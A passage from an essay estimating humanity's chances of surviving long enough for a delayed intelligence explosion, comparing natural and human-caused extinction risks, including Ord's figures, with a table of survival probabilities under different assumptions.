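The chance would fall below one half after about 380 years, so it hardly matters that Earth should remain habitable for a billion years.

The risk from nature is far lower. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated it in 2019 from how long our species has survived, which is at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in a million. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been 10%. The true yearly rate is therefore almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000.

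Only survivors can make this calculation, so survival may look more likely than it was. But the result agrees with the extinction rates of other mammals, which do not depend on human survival. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the total natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that stayed constant, humanity would have a 99.9% chance of surviving another thousand years and a 50% chance of surviving another 690,000. Natural risks alone could therefore end the possibility of a later start more than a thousand times sooner than the brightening Sun would, unless people learned to prevent asteroid impacts and other disasters or settled beyond Earth.

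Nearly all of Ord's one-in-six risk comes from human activity, and the largest part is a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe caused by AI that people fail to control. The total is therefore a poor estimate of the risk during a long wait for an intelligence explosion. An AI catastrophe might well be an intelligence explosion that went badly, and so not an obstacle to one. If AI stayed too weak to cause such a catastrophe, most of the AI risk would be absent. Removing all of it leaves a risk of 1 − (5/6)/(9/10), or about 7.4% per century, if the AI risk is independent of the others. At that rate, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten centuries is 46%.

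There is also little reason to expect these risks to stay constant. Ord's figure was a judgement about one century, and he thought the present period of high risk would either end in catastrophe or give way to a safer one. He gave humanity about even odds of avoiding every existential catastrophe and fulfilling its potential, which is inconsistent with a one-in-six risk per century lasting even a thousand years. People may learn to control new weapons and diseases. Settlements on other planets could also survive a disaster on Earth, although they would offer less protection against a hostile AI or a war that spread between planets.

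Uncertainty about the risk also raises the chance of long survival. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be one in three per century or zero. The average risk for the next century is one in six, but the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten centuries is 51%, almost all of it from the possibility that the risk is zero. Applying the average risk to every century understates this chance because it ignores the evidence that each century of survival would provide about the true risk.

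| Assumption about risk | No catastrophe for 1,000 years | No catastrophe for 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| One in six every century | 16% | about 1 in 80 million |
| The same without the AI risk (7.4% every century) | 46% | 0.05% |
| Equally likely to be one in three every century or zero | 51% | 50% |
| One in six in the first century, then halving each century | 70% | 70% |
| Natural risk only (1 in 10,000 every century) | 99.9% | 99% |

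Over long periods, whether the risk stays constant therefore matters more than its starting level. The risk could also rise if new technology lets smaller groups cause greater destruction. Even a rare event has many chances to happen in a thousand years. None of the first four rows is a measurement, but anyone who expects a singularity to begin several thousand years from now has to believe that the risk will fall substantially or was never high.

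Over a delay of 1,000 years, even the natural risk, at about 0.1%, is 5,000 times the share of reachable galaxies lost. A civilisation deciding whether to postpone an intelligence explosion should therefore compare the danger of proceeding with the danger of waiting, and can largely ignore the loss of galaxies.

A singularity could still happen after human extinction, since another species might develop technology during the billion years that Earth should remain habitable. But only one species has done so in more than 500 million years of animal life.

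The risk of catastrophe also lowers the chance of a very late onset. In the trial models, after allowing for recent progress, the chance that human-level AI would not arrive before the year 3000 was about 3% to 11%. Those figures include futures in which nobody is left to build it. If the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for that long is roughly 46%, and the two probabilities are independent, the chance that a civilisation reaches the year 3000 without human-level AI but still able to develop it is only about 1% to 5%.
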